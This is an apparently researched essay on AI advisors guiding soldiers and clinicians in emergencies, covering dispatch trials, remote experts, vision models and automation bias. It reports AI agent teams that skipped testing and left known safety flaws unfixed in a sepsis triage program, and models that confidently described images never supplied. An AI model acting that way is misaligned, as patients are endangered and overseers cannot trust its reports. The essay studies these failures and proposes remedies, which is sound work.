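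The call-takers had some reason to doubt the alerts, since more than four in five were false. The software also gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. When alerts are unexplained and usually wrong, a call-taker may sensibly keep asking questions. But Blomberg and colleagues calculated that believing every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7 percent. They also thought, in hindsight, that they should have trained the call-takers more.

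The trial had little chance of finding a benefit. The researchers chose its size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but call-takers without alerts already recognized 90.5 percent of the arrests in the comparison, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

The result still shows that an expert who filters an AI's advice can remove good advice along with bad. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 of them wrong. An expert catches 80 percent of the wrong ones but also rejects 2 percent of the good ones. She stops 40 mistakes and loses 19 good suggestions, which leaves 29 failures instead of 50. If a better AI makes only 10 mistakes, the same expert stops 8 of them but rejects about 20 good suggestions, which leaves about 22 failures instead of 10. This calculation is crude because it counts every rejected good suggestion as a failure, when the expert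 may have an equally good plan of her own. Still, an expert has to become more selective about overruling the AI as it improves.

### What emergency services have tried since

A later trial had a slightly better result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centers where several lower-priority patients are sometimes waiting when one ambulance becomes free. In 1,245 such situations, the dispatcher selected the patients and had the software compare them. In a randomly chosen half, the screen marked the patient at highest risk, in red if the software's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before deciding which patient would get the ambulance.

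With the software's help, the ambulance went first to the sickest patient in 68.3 percent of situations, compared with 62.5 percent without it. The researchers judged who was sickest from vital signs, usually the first ones the ambulance crew measured, and counted ties as correct. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and they stopped short of the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. A simulation before the trial suggested that the software alone would be right about 70 percent of the time, so it isn't clear that the dispatchers improved on it.

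Even so, timing may help explain why the Swedish software had more effect than Copenhagen's. The Swedish dispatcher asked for advice when she had a choice to make, while the Copenhagen alerts appeared in the middle of a conversation. The Swedish display also showed how confident the software was.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for research published from 2021 to August 2026 and found 18 studies, of which these two were the only randomized trials. They rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and concluded that AI is still far from routine use in emergency services. They want dispatchers to keep the final decision, with a record of what the AI recommended and when someone overrode it.

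Two of the other studies show both the promise of such software and a limit on how well an expert can filter out its errors. In one, software recognized cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. In the other, the arrests that software missed often involved callers who said the patient was breathing normally, or who had trouble with the language. A call-taker who hears the same misleading words may well make the same mistake, so she is a poor check on that kind of error.

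A planned Canadian study will try to provide the missing explanations. According to The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?*, its software will show call-takers how likely a cardiac arrest is and why, for example because the caller said the patient was "making strange sounds". Several call centers will alternate between periods with and without the software. The researchers will measure whether call-takers trust and use it, and whether more patients survive. Christian Vaillancourt, who leads the project, says early testing suggests that survival could improve by about five percent. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) explores similar support for recognizing strokes.

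### Delay, lost links and experts who only relay

Going through an expert takes time, because she has to read the suggestion, compare it with what she knows about the patient, and speak. If this adds 15 seconds to each of eight instructions, the rifleman finishes two minutes later, and a man bleeding heavily from the thigh may die in that time. A developer could let the app give the standard first steps directly and bring in the expert for decisions that the standard steps don't cover.

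*Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) reports a related idea from a meeting of surgeons, engineers and officials in Indianapolis. Participants wanted remote guidance to have two modes: only brief, lifesaving instructions in a crisis, and explanation and discussion at other times. They expected remote experts to keep control of critical decisions while machines did structured parts of the work.

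The expert is also unavailable when jamming cuts the link. The workshop proposed that the system then instruct the medic itself, with short videos for each step and images projected onto the patient. A military system therefore has to be safe without the expert. Adding a surgeon may improve its advice when the radio works, but the developer still has to test the system without one.

Even with a good link, a hurried expert may just read out what is on her screen. The residents in the second McGill group were told to do this, and their students did no better on the realistic tumor than students who heard the AI's voice. In the field it could do harm, because the rifleman, like Hofling's nurses, would probably trust a doctor's voice. The surgeon would then be responsible for a decision she had not really made. To avoid this, she needs to see the facts behind a suggestion and have enough time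 to disagree.

### One expert supervising many operators

There will never be a trauma surgeon for every casualty, so supporters of this view want each expert to supervise several operators. Wachs describes a "1-to-N command hierarchy" for mass casualties, in which one remote expert gives general directions to several partly autonomous robots that work out the details. The idea came from a short group discussion at a workshop, where nobody tested it. It also concerned robots, and a human medic would probably need more of the expert's time because he can misunderstand a general direction or argue with it.

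Waiting times limit how many operators an expert can cover. Suppose each operator needs a new decision about 20 minutes after getting the last one, and each decision takes the expert two minutes on average. If both times vary at random, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of just under one minute with five operators. With eight, the wait is a little over two minutes, although the expert is still free for a third of the time. With twelve, it is more than five minutes. An expert with spare time may therefore still respond too slowly to an emergency such as a bleeding artery.

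The AI could shorten the wait by putting the most urgent requests first, much as the Swedish software ranked patients, or by handling easy cases itself. But the AI would then determine which of its own decisions the expert checks, and she can't correct a mistake in a case she never sees. She would also have to check a random sample of the supposedly easy cases, which would use up some of the time the AI saved.

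### When the remote team contains several AI agents

The remote side may also use several AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with some independence. One could track vital signs, another calculate drug doses and a third plan the evacuation, and the expert would receive their combined advice. A team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model, even though dividing the work seems sensible.

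Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

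With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't use a model's general ability or its record working alone to predict how a team will behave.

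Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer missed patients, and they were less likely to fix the problems they did discover. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between the single agent and the team on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap on the news task less well.

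Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including group chats and having agents review each other's work. Telling every programmer agent that it was responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one programmer agent the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety lead without the document raised it by 26 points, but less consistently across models.

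All five models came from one company, and writing a program is very different from advising a medic. But the same failure could happen on the rifleman's remote team. If his comrade is in pain, one agent might calculate a morphine dose that would be right for a healthy man of the same weight, while another records that the comrade's blood pressure is falling. Morphine can lower it further, but neither agent has the job of comparing the dose with the blood pressure.

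It may be better to make one agent the safety lead, rather than the human expert. The expert may have seven other operators waiting, and if she relies on the agents to report problems, she won't hear about one that none of them looked for. The lead agent would check the combined advice against the casualty's condition before it reaches her. It would hold back the advice to give morphine, show her the falling blood pressure and ask her to choose another painkiller.

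## How much of the scene an AI advisor can perceive

The main reason to defer to the operator is that she can see more of the scene than the advisor can, so the case for deferring weakens as the advisor sees more of it. Firm instructions are safe only if the advisor knows what is happening, and they can fail badly when it doesn't, as they did at Grenfell Tower. An advisor can challenge only the mistakes it notices. A remote expert who filters an AI's suggestions is limited in much the same way, because she usually depends on the same camera and sensors.

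### What distance hides

Suppose the rifleman clips his phone to his chest so the app can use its camera. The app can see the strap and the soaked trouser leg, but it can't feel his comrade's cold, damp skin or hard belly, and it can't smell leaking fuel. It will also miss a wound in the back or a gunman behind the next wall if the camera isn't pointing at them. The rifleman may notice some of this without trying, and he can check most of the rest if the app asks.

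A camera can also show an action without showing whether it is working. According to the *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness*, video instructions improve chest compression rate and hand position but do not clearly improve depth. This is plausible because a phone pointed at a chest shows where the hands are much better than how far they sink.

The app has advantages too. With a sensor on the casualty, it can detect a pulse climbing from 95 to 125 over half an hour, which someone who feels for it now and then could easily miss. It can track exactly how long the tourniquet has been on. It can also compare the steps taken with a list of those that should have been taken. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* describes hospital software that did this in 30 trauma cases. Teams most often left out tranexamic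 acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in 10 cases where it may have been appropriate. However, 16 percent of the software's recommendations were unsuitable for the patient.

Skipped steps are harder to catch by camera because there is nothing to film. The system in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) identifies omitted steps only after the video has ended, which is fine for reviewing a training exercise but too late to help a casualty. During treatment, the app would do better to ask about any step that is overdue.

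### What a human expert gains from a picture

In *Evaluation of an augmented reality platform for austere surgical telementoring*, Rojas-Muñoz, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested how much a view of the scene helps when the advisor is human. Twenty US Navy corpsmen in Virginia performed a cricothyroidotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, on a patient simulator. Smoke and recorded gunfire filled the room. Surgeons in Indiana guided each corpsman through the operation twice, using two setups in random order. In one, the surgeon could only talk and listen over a speakerphone. In the other, the corpsman also wore a headset that sent the surgeon live video and displayed the surgeon's drawings, such as an incision line, on the simulator's neck.

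The researchers discarded one corpsman's results because he had received no guidance in one attempt. The table gives the results for the other 19.

| | Headset and audio | Audio only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met all three critical criteria (open airway, correct location, safe technique) | 89% | 63% | 0.04 |
| Average score for the ten steps, out of 5 | 3.38 | 2.99 | 0.01 |
| Evaluator's overall rating, out of 100 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 0.02 |
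| Average time | 275 seconds | 272 seconds | 0.94 |

Corpsmen improved most clearly at inflating the cuff that holds the tube in place and checking that both sides of the chest rose. These steps are easy to do badly or forget, and a surgeon who can see the patient can point out the mistake. With video, surgeons corrected each corpsman about four times.

The trial can't separate the effect of the surgeon's view from that of the drawings because it changed both at once. Surgeons also gave almost twice as much guidance with the headset (107 seconds compared with 57), and the evaluators were in the room and could see which method each corpsman was using. Still, a better view may be what made the extra guidance possible, and the extra guidance didn't slow the corpsmen down.

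Video also changes experts' judgement in real emergencies. In *Live video from bystanders' smartphones to medical dispatchers in real emergencies*, Copenhagen dispatchers revised their assessment of the patient after seeing the video in 51.1 percent of the calls that researchers followed up. They judged 38.2 percent of patients less ill than before and 12.9 percent more ill. The study doesn't show how often the revised assessments were right.

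### What AI models recognize through a medic's camera

An AI advisor must be able to interpret what a camera shows to gain as much from it as these surgeons and dispatchers do. *EgoMAGIC* (VanVoorst, Walczak et al., 2026) describes 3,355 videos of 50 medical tasks, most filmed from the helmets of combat-care instructors. DARPA paid for the collection as part of a program to build assistants into augmented-reality headsets. Research teams trained models on eight of the tasks, then tested them on five new recordings of each. The models had to identify each step and roughly when it began and ended.

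The two better models found 67 percent of the steps in packing a wound, and 91 percent of their detections were correct. They did worst with a tourniquet, the treatment the rifleman most needs help with. They found only 22 and 27 percent of the steps, and about half of their detections were wrong. Wound packing has three long steps, while applying a tourniquet has eight, some of which overlap or last less than a second. A tourniquet is also a floppy strap that changes shape as people use it.

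Those models had at least trained on the tasks they were tested on. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of AI Action Recognition Models for Combat Casualty Care*, a 2026 military research poster by Zhuo, VanVoorst and colleagues, tested whether models could recognize actions in procedures they had not trained on. The researchers trained four models on Trauma THOMPSON, which has 220 videos of five procedures, and tested them on the 50 procedures in EgoMAGIC. One model, MViTv2, uses only video, and the other three, Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, combine vision with language.

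| Procedure | MViTv2 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a patient by stretcher or sled | 53% | 11% | 10% | 15% |
| Applying a leg traction device | 49% | 8% | 2% | 12% |
| Rescue breathing | 0% | 0% | 4% | 61% |
| Treating an impaled casualty | 0% | 0% | 38% | 15% |
| Tourniquets, including those for the groin or armpit | 30% | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| Washing and shielding an eye | 0% | 19% | 25% | 32% |

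These percentages measure what the poster calls "transfer efficiency", the share of actions a model recognized among those that occur in both collections. The measure excludes actions that appear only in EgoMAGIC, so a model could score well and still miss much of a procedure. Even on this generous measure, 21 of the 24 results are below 40 percent. Zhuo and colleagues emphasize the 61 percent for rescue breathing and conclude that field assistants won't need exhaustive video of every kind of injury. That seems optimistic, since another model scored zero on the same procedure and no model did well on all six. The poster leaves out the strongest commercial models, so its results don't show the best that AI can do in late 2026.

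Models do better with a simpler task. In *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026) gave five open models selected frames from training and field videos and asked them to choose the treatment shown from five options. The models chose correctly 67 to 85 percent of the time. The answer key is uncertain, though. Two physicians checked a sample, and each rated only 69 percent of the labels definitely correct.

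Kim and colleagues also asked the models questions that no one could answer from the frames, such as how much blood the casualty had lost or how many turns of the rod had stopped the bleeding. The models should have declined to answer, but the one that was best at naming treatments declined only 26 percent of the time, while two others declined 93 percent of the time. Declining may matter more for an advisor than naming treatments. If an app can't tell what treatment the rifleman is giving, it can ask him, but it may never ask about the bleeding if it has already made up an answer.

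Judging whether someone is performing a step correctly is even harder. *SiMing-Bench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 videos of medical students taking an exam on performing CPR, using a defibrillator and helping a patient breathe with a bag and mask. Agreement on each step was scored so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two physicians agreed with each other at 0.73, while GPT-5.2 agreed with the physicians at 0.05 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.02. Cutting the videos into separate steps barely helped. Both models now have successors, which may do better but would need to improve a lot to match the physicians.

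More encouragingly, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) reports that general models detect mistakes in cooking videos surprisingly well from a description of the task alone. But good scores on such tests can mislead. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) shows this with two benchmarks for live guidance. On one of them, a timer with no access to the video, which raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step, scored 0.37 for detecting mistakes, where 1 is perfect. The best published result was 0.27.

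Chen then trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same cooking video, one showing a finished step and the other an unfinished one. Both moments came equally long after their steps had begun, so the model had to use the picture rather than elapsed time to tell them apart. In new pairs, it recognized the finished step 90 to 92 percent of the time, but it recognized mistakes only 75 to 77 percent of the time. Training can improve this kind of perception, but nobody has yet shown the same result for applying a tourniquet in the dark.

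### Surgery through a shared camera

Keyhole surgery should suit an AI advisor much better. The surgeon works from a camera image, so the advisor can see almost everything she sees, although it can't feel the tissue resist her instruments. Better vision could also prevent injuries. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries during gallbladder removal. In 97 percent of them, the main cause was the surgeon misreading the anatomy, typically by mistaking the main bile duct for the small duct she meant to cut.

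In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022) ran several AI models during three gallbladder operations in Strasbourg. The models tracked the stage of the operation, the instruments and the anatomy. They also assessed whether the surgeon had achieved the "critical view of safety", which means clearing away enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. The system processed about 60 images a second without a malfunction, which shows that the equipment can keep up with an operation. All three patients went home the same day, but the researchers had hidden the system's output from the surgeons, so those outcomes can't be used to judge its advice.

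Few other studies have gone much further. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (2026) reviews 113 studies. Only 13 of them used AI in real time during surgery, each in between one and 51 operations. Five of the 13 did not show the surgeon the output, and only five reported the delay between the camera and the display. Leaving out the delay is a serious omission because an overlay that lags behind a moving instrument could mark the wrong tissue.

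Cosma and colleagues found no study in which AI reduced bile duct injuries. Researchers have often excluded patients with bleeding, scarring or severe inflammation, whose anatomy is hardest to read and who might benefit most. A system that rarely misses a structure can also produce many false detections. One system detected the main bile duct in 465 of 468 video clips that showed it, but also reported it in 25 of 31 clips that did not. A surgeon who trusted such a system could look for the duct in the wrong place. A planned Toronto trial listed by TrialX should provide better evidence because it will randomly assign 10 surgeons or fellows to operate with or without live AI guidance on 50 patients.

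### How to advise with a partial view

An advisor should say what it can't see when that affects the next action. If it tells a rifleman, "I can see the strap, but I can't see whether the bleeding has stopped," he knows what he needs to check. A long list of everything outside the frame would only waste his time.

A language model can't be relied on to notice such gaps by itself. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with questions about images that weren't provided. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time. If the rifleman's camera fails, a model like these might keep describing a dry bandage. Separate software should therefore check that new pictures are arriving. When they stop, it should tell the model and block any statement that depends on current pictures.

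The advisor should then ask the operator to look or feel, with an instruction specific enough to get the missing information. If it asks "Is he bleeding anywhere else?", the rifleman is likely to glance and say no. "Slide your hand under his back, then look at your palm" makes him check somewhere the camera can't see. If the camera seems to show fresh blood and the rifleman says the bleeding has stopped, the app should have him wipe the skin and look again. It should not overrule him based on the image unless tests have shown that it reliably recognizes fresh bleeding in similar conditions.

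Observations also go out of date, and how quickly depends on what is happening. Suppose a tourniquet has a 10 percent chance of working loose during every ten minutes that soldiers carry the casualty, and a 1 percent chance during every ten minutes that he lies still. If the app accepts no more than a 2 percent chance that the strap has loosened since the last check, it should ask for another check about every two minutes on the move and every twenty minutes at rest. A developer could replace these invented figures with measured ones. The app should state the interval aloud ("Check the strap again in two minutes, or sooner if you drop him") so that the rifleman knows when to stop relying on the last check, even if the app falls silent.

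### When the view or the link is lost

In the cricothyroidotomy trial, smoke made the headset lose track of its position several times, which could shift the surgeon's drawings out of place on the neck. Someone had to reset the system by hand, and Rojas-Muñoz and colleagues want it to recover automatically. Because a misplaced incision line is worse than none, the safest response until then is to remove the drawings at once and continue by voice.

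Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers had to decide on the response before they tried to add video, so a failed connection could not delay the ambulance. Almost one in five attempts to add video failed. An AI advisor can likewise start with an instruction that is safe to give without a picture, then refine it if a picture becomes available.

If only the camera fails, the app can go back to asking questions, as a call-taker does. If a remote expert drops out, the app should tell the operator that it is taking over. The operator also needs to know in advance what to do if he loses all contact. Once the bleeding has stopped, the app might tell the rifleman: "If you lose me, leave the strap tight. If blood comes through, tighten it or put the second strap above it. Keep him warm and get him to a medic."

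When the connection returns, the advisor should begin by asking what has changed instead of resuming at the step where it left off. During the outage, the rifleman may have moved his comrade, added a second tourniquet or been wounded himself.

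## Whether operators follow good advice and reject bad advice under pressure

An advisor that can see the wound still has to get the operator to follow its advice. The rifleman may ignore a correct instruction to tighten the strap, or obey a mistaken one to loosen it. Both errors are hard to avoid for someone with little medical knowledge and only seconds to decide. Simple arithmetic shows when operators do better by using their own judgement than by always obeying.

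### When judgement beats obedience

Suppose the operator has two options, only one of which is right, and the advisor recommends one of them. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *a* the rate at which the operator follows right advice, and *b* the rate at which he follows wrong advice. He succeeds if he follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so his chance of success is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). If he always follows the advice, his chance is *p*.

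Say *p* is 0.90, *a* is 0.80 and *b* is 0.50. In 100 decisions, he follows right advice 72 times and rejects wrong advice 5 times, so he succeeds 77 times. If he obeyed every time, he would succeed 90 times. He catches half of the advisor's mistakes, but he rejects 18 good recommendations to avoid 5 bad ones. If *a* rises to 0.98 and nothing else changes, his chance of success is 0.932, which is better than the 0.90 he would get by always obeying.

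An operator does better by using his judgement than by always obeying when (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) is greater than *p*(1 − *a*), meaning that he rejects more wrong advice than right advice. The table shows how much of the right advice he has to follow for this to hold if he rejects half of the wrong advice.

| How often the advice is right | Share of right advice he must follow for judgement to win |
|---|---|
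| 70% | More than 78.6% |
| 90% | More than 94.4% |
| 95% | More than 97.4% |
| 99% | More than 99.5% |

An operator whose changes improve a mediocre advisor's advice may therefore make a good advisor's advice worse. Similarly, an expert who filters an AI's suggestions has to become more selective as the AI improves.

The same person can judge some advice well and other advice poorly. The rifleman knows which leg is bleeding, so he might follow 99 percent of right advice about that and only 5 percent of wrong advice. He would then do better to use his own judgement than to always obey the app, even if the app is right 98 percent of the time. On whether a bandage will do, he might follow 80 percent of right advice and 70 percent of wrong advice, and he would do better to obey any app that is right more than 60 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but they support leaving each part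 of the decision to whoever knows more about it.

The model ignores delay, although weighing advice takes time that a bleeding man may not have. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose following wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice. With the figures that gave 77 successes, using judgement then does less harm than always following the advice if *k* is more than 3.6. An operator should therefore be more willing to question an instruction to remove a tourniquet than an instruction to check it again.

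Real decisions also have more than two options, so rejecting wrong advice doesn't guarantee the right choice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides real values for the model. Thirteen Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice, and in 140 consultations an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as they talked. Its main suggestion was right in 89 of them (*p* = 0.64). The doctors' first diagnosis matched that suggestion in 73 of the 89 consultations where it was right (*a* = 0.82) and in 29 of the 51 where it was wrong (*b* = 0.57).

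The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations, or 56 percent. They rejected a wrong suggestion 22 times but apparently found the right diagnosis in at most six of those cases. If there had been only two options to choose from, they would have been right 68 percent of the time. Always adopting the main suggestion would have been right 64 percent of the time, but with so few consultations, all deliberately difficult, the gap between that and the doctors' 56 percent could be due to chance.

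The assistant still seems to have helped. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations when they could see its suggestions, compared with 65 percent when they couldn't. They also agreed with more of its wrong suggestions when they could see them (57 percent compared with 40 percent), but this difference was not statistically significant.

### The Czech ventilator study

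*Conversational AI in tactical combat casualty care*, by Páleník, Soták and colleagues (2025), reports a test of 42 combat medics from four units of the Czech armed forces. In February 2025, each medic adjusted a ventilator, a machine that breathes for a patient, in ten simulated battlefield scenarios, five with help from GPT-4o and five alone.

According to the trial's registration, Charles University's *Conversational AI in Tactical Casualty Care*, the medics were to consult the model on a handheld device about the patient's blood gases, vital signs and current ventilator settings. All had to complete ventilator training and pass tests first. Medics with advanced critical care training could not take part.

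Medics were 79.7 percent more accurate with the AI, a relative gain that would raise a score of 10 points to about 18. Less experienced medics benefited most. Accuracy improved most for the volume of each breath (164.2 percent), which depends on calculating the patient's ideal body weight. The gain was 105.9 percent for the oxygen concentration, 60.6 percent for the pressure left in the lungs after each breath, and only 19 percent for the ratio of breathing in to breathing out.

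The AI's recommendations still scored higher than the medics who had access to them. The medics' changes did more harm than good overall, as in the example where the operator rejected 18 good recommendations. The medics may have distrusted some recommendations, misread them or tried to improve on them.

Páleník and colleagues don't argue from this that medics should be told to obey the system, though it could support that argument. They call their results exploratory until someone has tested the system in the field, and say it is not ready for operational use. They also want human oversight, with medics remaining accountable for their actions.

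Their caution is justified, because the task suited the AI unusually well. Ventilator settings have written standards, such as the Joint Trauma System's *Mechanical Ventilation Basics* (2025). The researchers had customized GPT-4o with the Joint Trauma System's guidelines and TCCC protocols, and according to the registration they planned to score the medics against TCCC standards, so the AI was working from much the same rules as the people who marked the answers. It also received the patient's condition as numbers and didn't have to rely on a shaky picture and a frightened person's description.

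A simulated patient also gives the medic few chances to notice something the AI has missed, such as a kinked tube or a chest that rises on only one side. Researchers would have to give medics dangerous advice on purpose to learn whether they would catch it. The study is good evidence that medics with basic training can fail to benefit from correct advice about a calculation, but it doesn't show who should decide when the right advice depends on conditions at the scene.

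Haste can't fully explain why people fail to use good advice, since doctors can fail to use it even when they have plenty of time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

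### The robot in the smoke

People can also follow a machine after they have seen it fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known demonstration, an experiment at Georgia Tech. The experiment is ten years old, and a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had little intelligence of its own.

For Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them the study's real purpose. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing toward an exit at the back of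 the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had used to come in.

All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it perform badly. The researchers then told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, and in some trials it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

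The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" in the emergency, like the unseen doctor who telephoned Hofling's nurses. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they also considered more ordinary explanations. The volunteers may have realized that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Going to an unfamiliar back exit may also be reasonable if the hallway is full of smoke. The dark room is stronger evidence of misplaced trust, though few people faced it.

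Volunteers doubted the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. An army therefore shouldn't assume that a soldier who criticizes an app in the classroom will question it in combat.

### Automation bias in clinicians and cadets

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Most experiments study wrong recommendations because researchers can easily insert them.

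*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
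|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and an error rate of 30 percent may be higher than a hospital would accept in a real product. With a more accurate product, radiologists would see fewer errors but might check less carefully.

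Inexperienced people also often have the most to gain from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. When the model's output was biased, much of the improvement disappeared. The rifleman depends even more on the quality of the advice than the less experienced physicians did.

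Cadets at West Point, who are training to be US Army officers, did better than these radiologists, though their task was simpler. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to give a first answer. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from several countries.

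In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, an AI gave wrong advice about half the time. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill in practice rounds, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets who received wrong advice switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this because the civilians took the test in 2022, the cadets took it in 2025, and people weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent right during practice, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The adjustment may not have removed all of that advantage.

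Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 44 to 45 percent of trials. However, they counted right advice as rejected whenever a participant didn't switch answers, and the count appears to include people whose first answer was already right. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often soldiers refuse advice they need.

Automation bias also depends on how hard it is to check or correct the AI's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data and could correct an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that clinicians defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

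Operators in the field can easily check some advice but have no way to check the rest. A rifleman applying a tourniquet can look down to see whether the strap is above the wound, but he can't check a drug dose. A developer can reduce automation bias by building advice around things the operator can check at a glance, and should not rely on the operator to catch errors in other advice.

### What time pressure changes

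Researchers have found that time pressure can either increase or decrease people's trust in a machine. Trust might rise because following the machine saves effort, or fall because people have no time to take in its advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

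| With AI estimates | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer changed to a wrong one, in line with the AI's error | 7% | 7% |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error in all cases, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |

An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the threshold for a genetic test. The countdown did not make the experts abandon right answers more often, but when they did abandon one under it, they moved closer to the AI's estimate and made larger errors. There were only 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without, so the comparison of error sizes is shaky. Some experts might also have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI advice.

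The AI still reduced the average error, with and without the countdown. But around the 25 percent threshold, the experts changed 38 right answers to wrong ones and only 29 wrong answers to right ones. An advisor can therefore reduce the average error while making the decision that matters, which side of the threshold a case falls on, slightly worse. The AI was very accurate on only about half of the images, so a better one would probably have done less harm.

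In an emergency, whether operators see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer may matter more than how much pressure they are under. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support for emergency medicine, reviews experiments suggesting that people in a hurry tend to stick with whichever answer comes first, the AI's or their own. With more time, people who had answered first were more willing to switch to the AI's answer.

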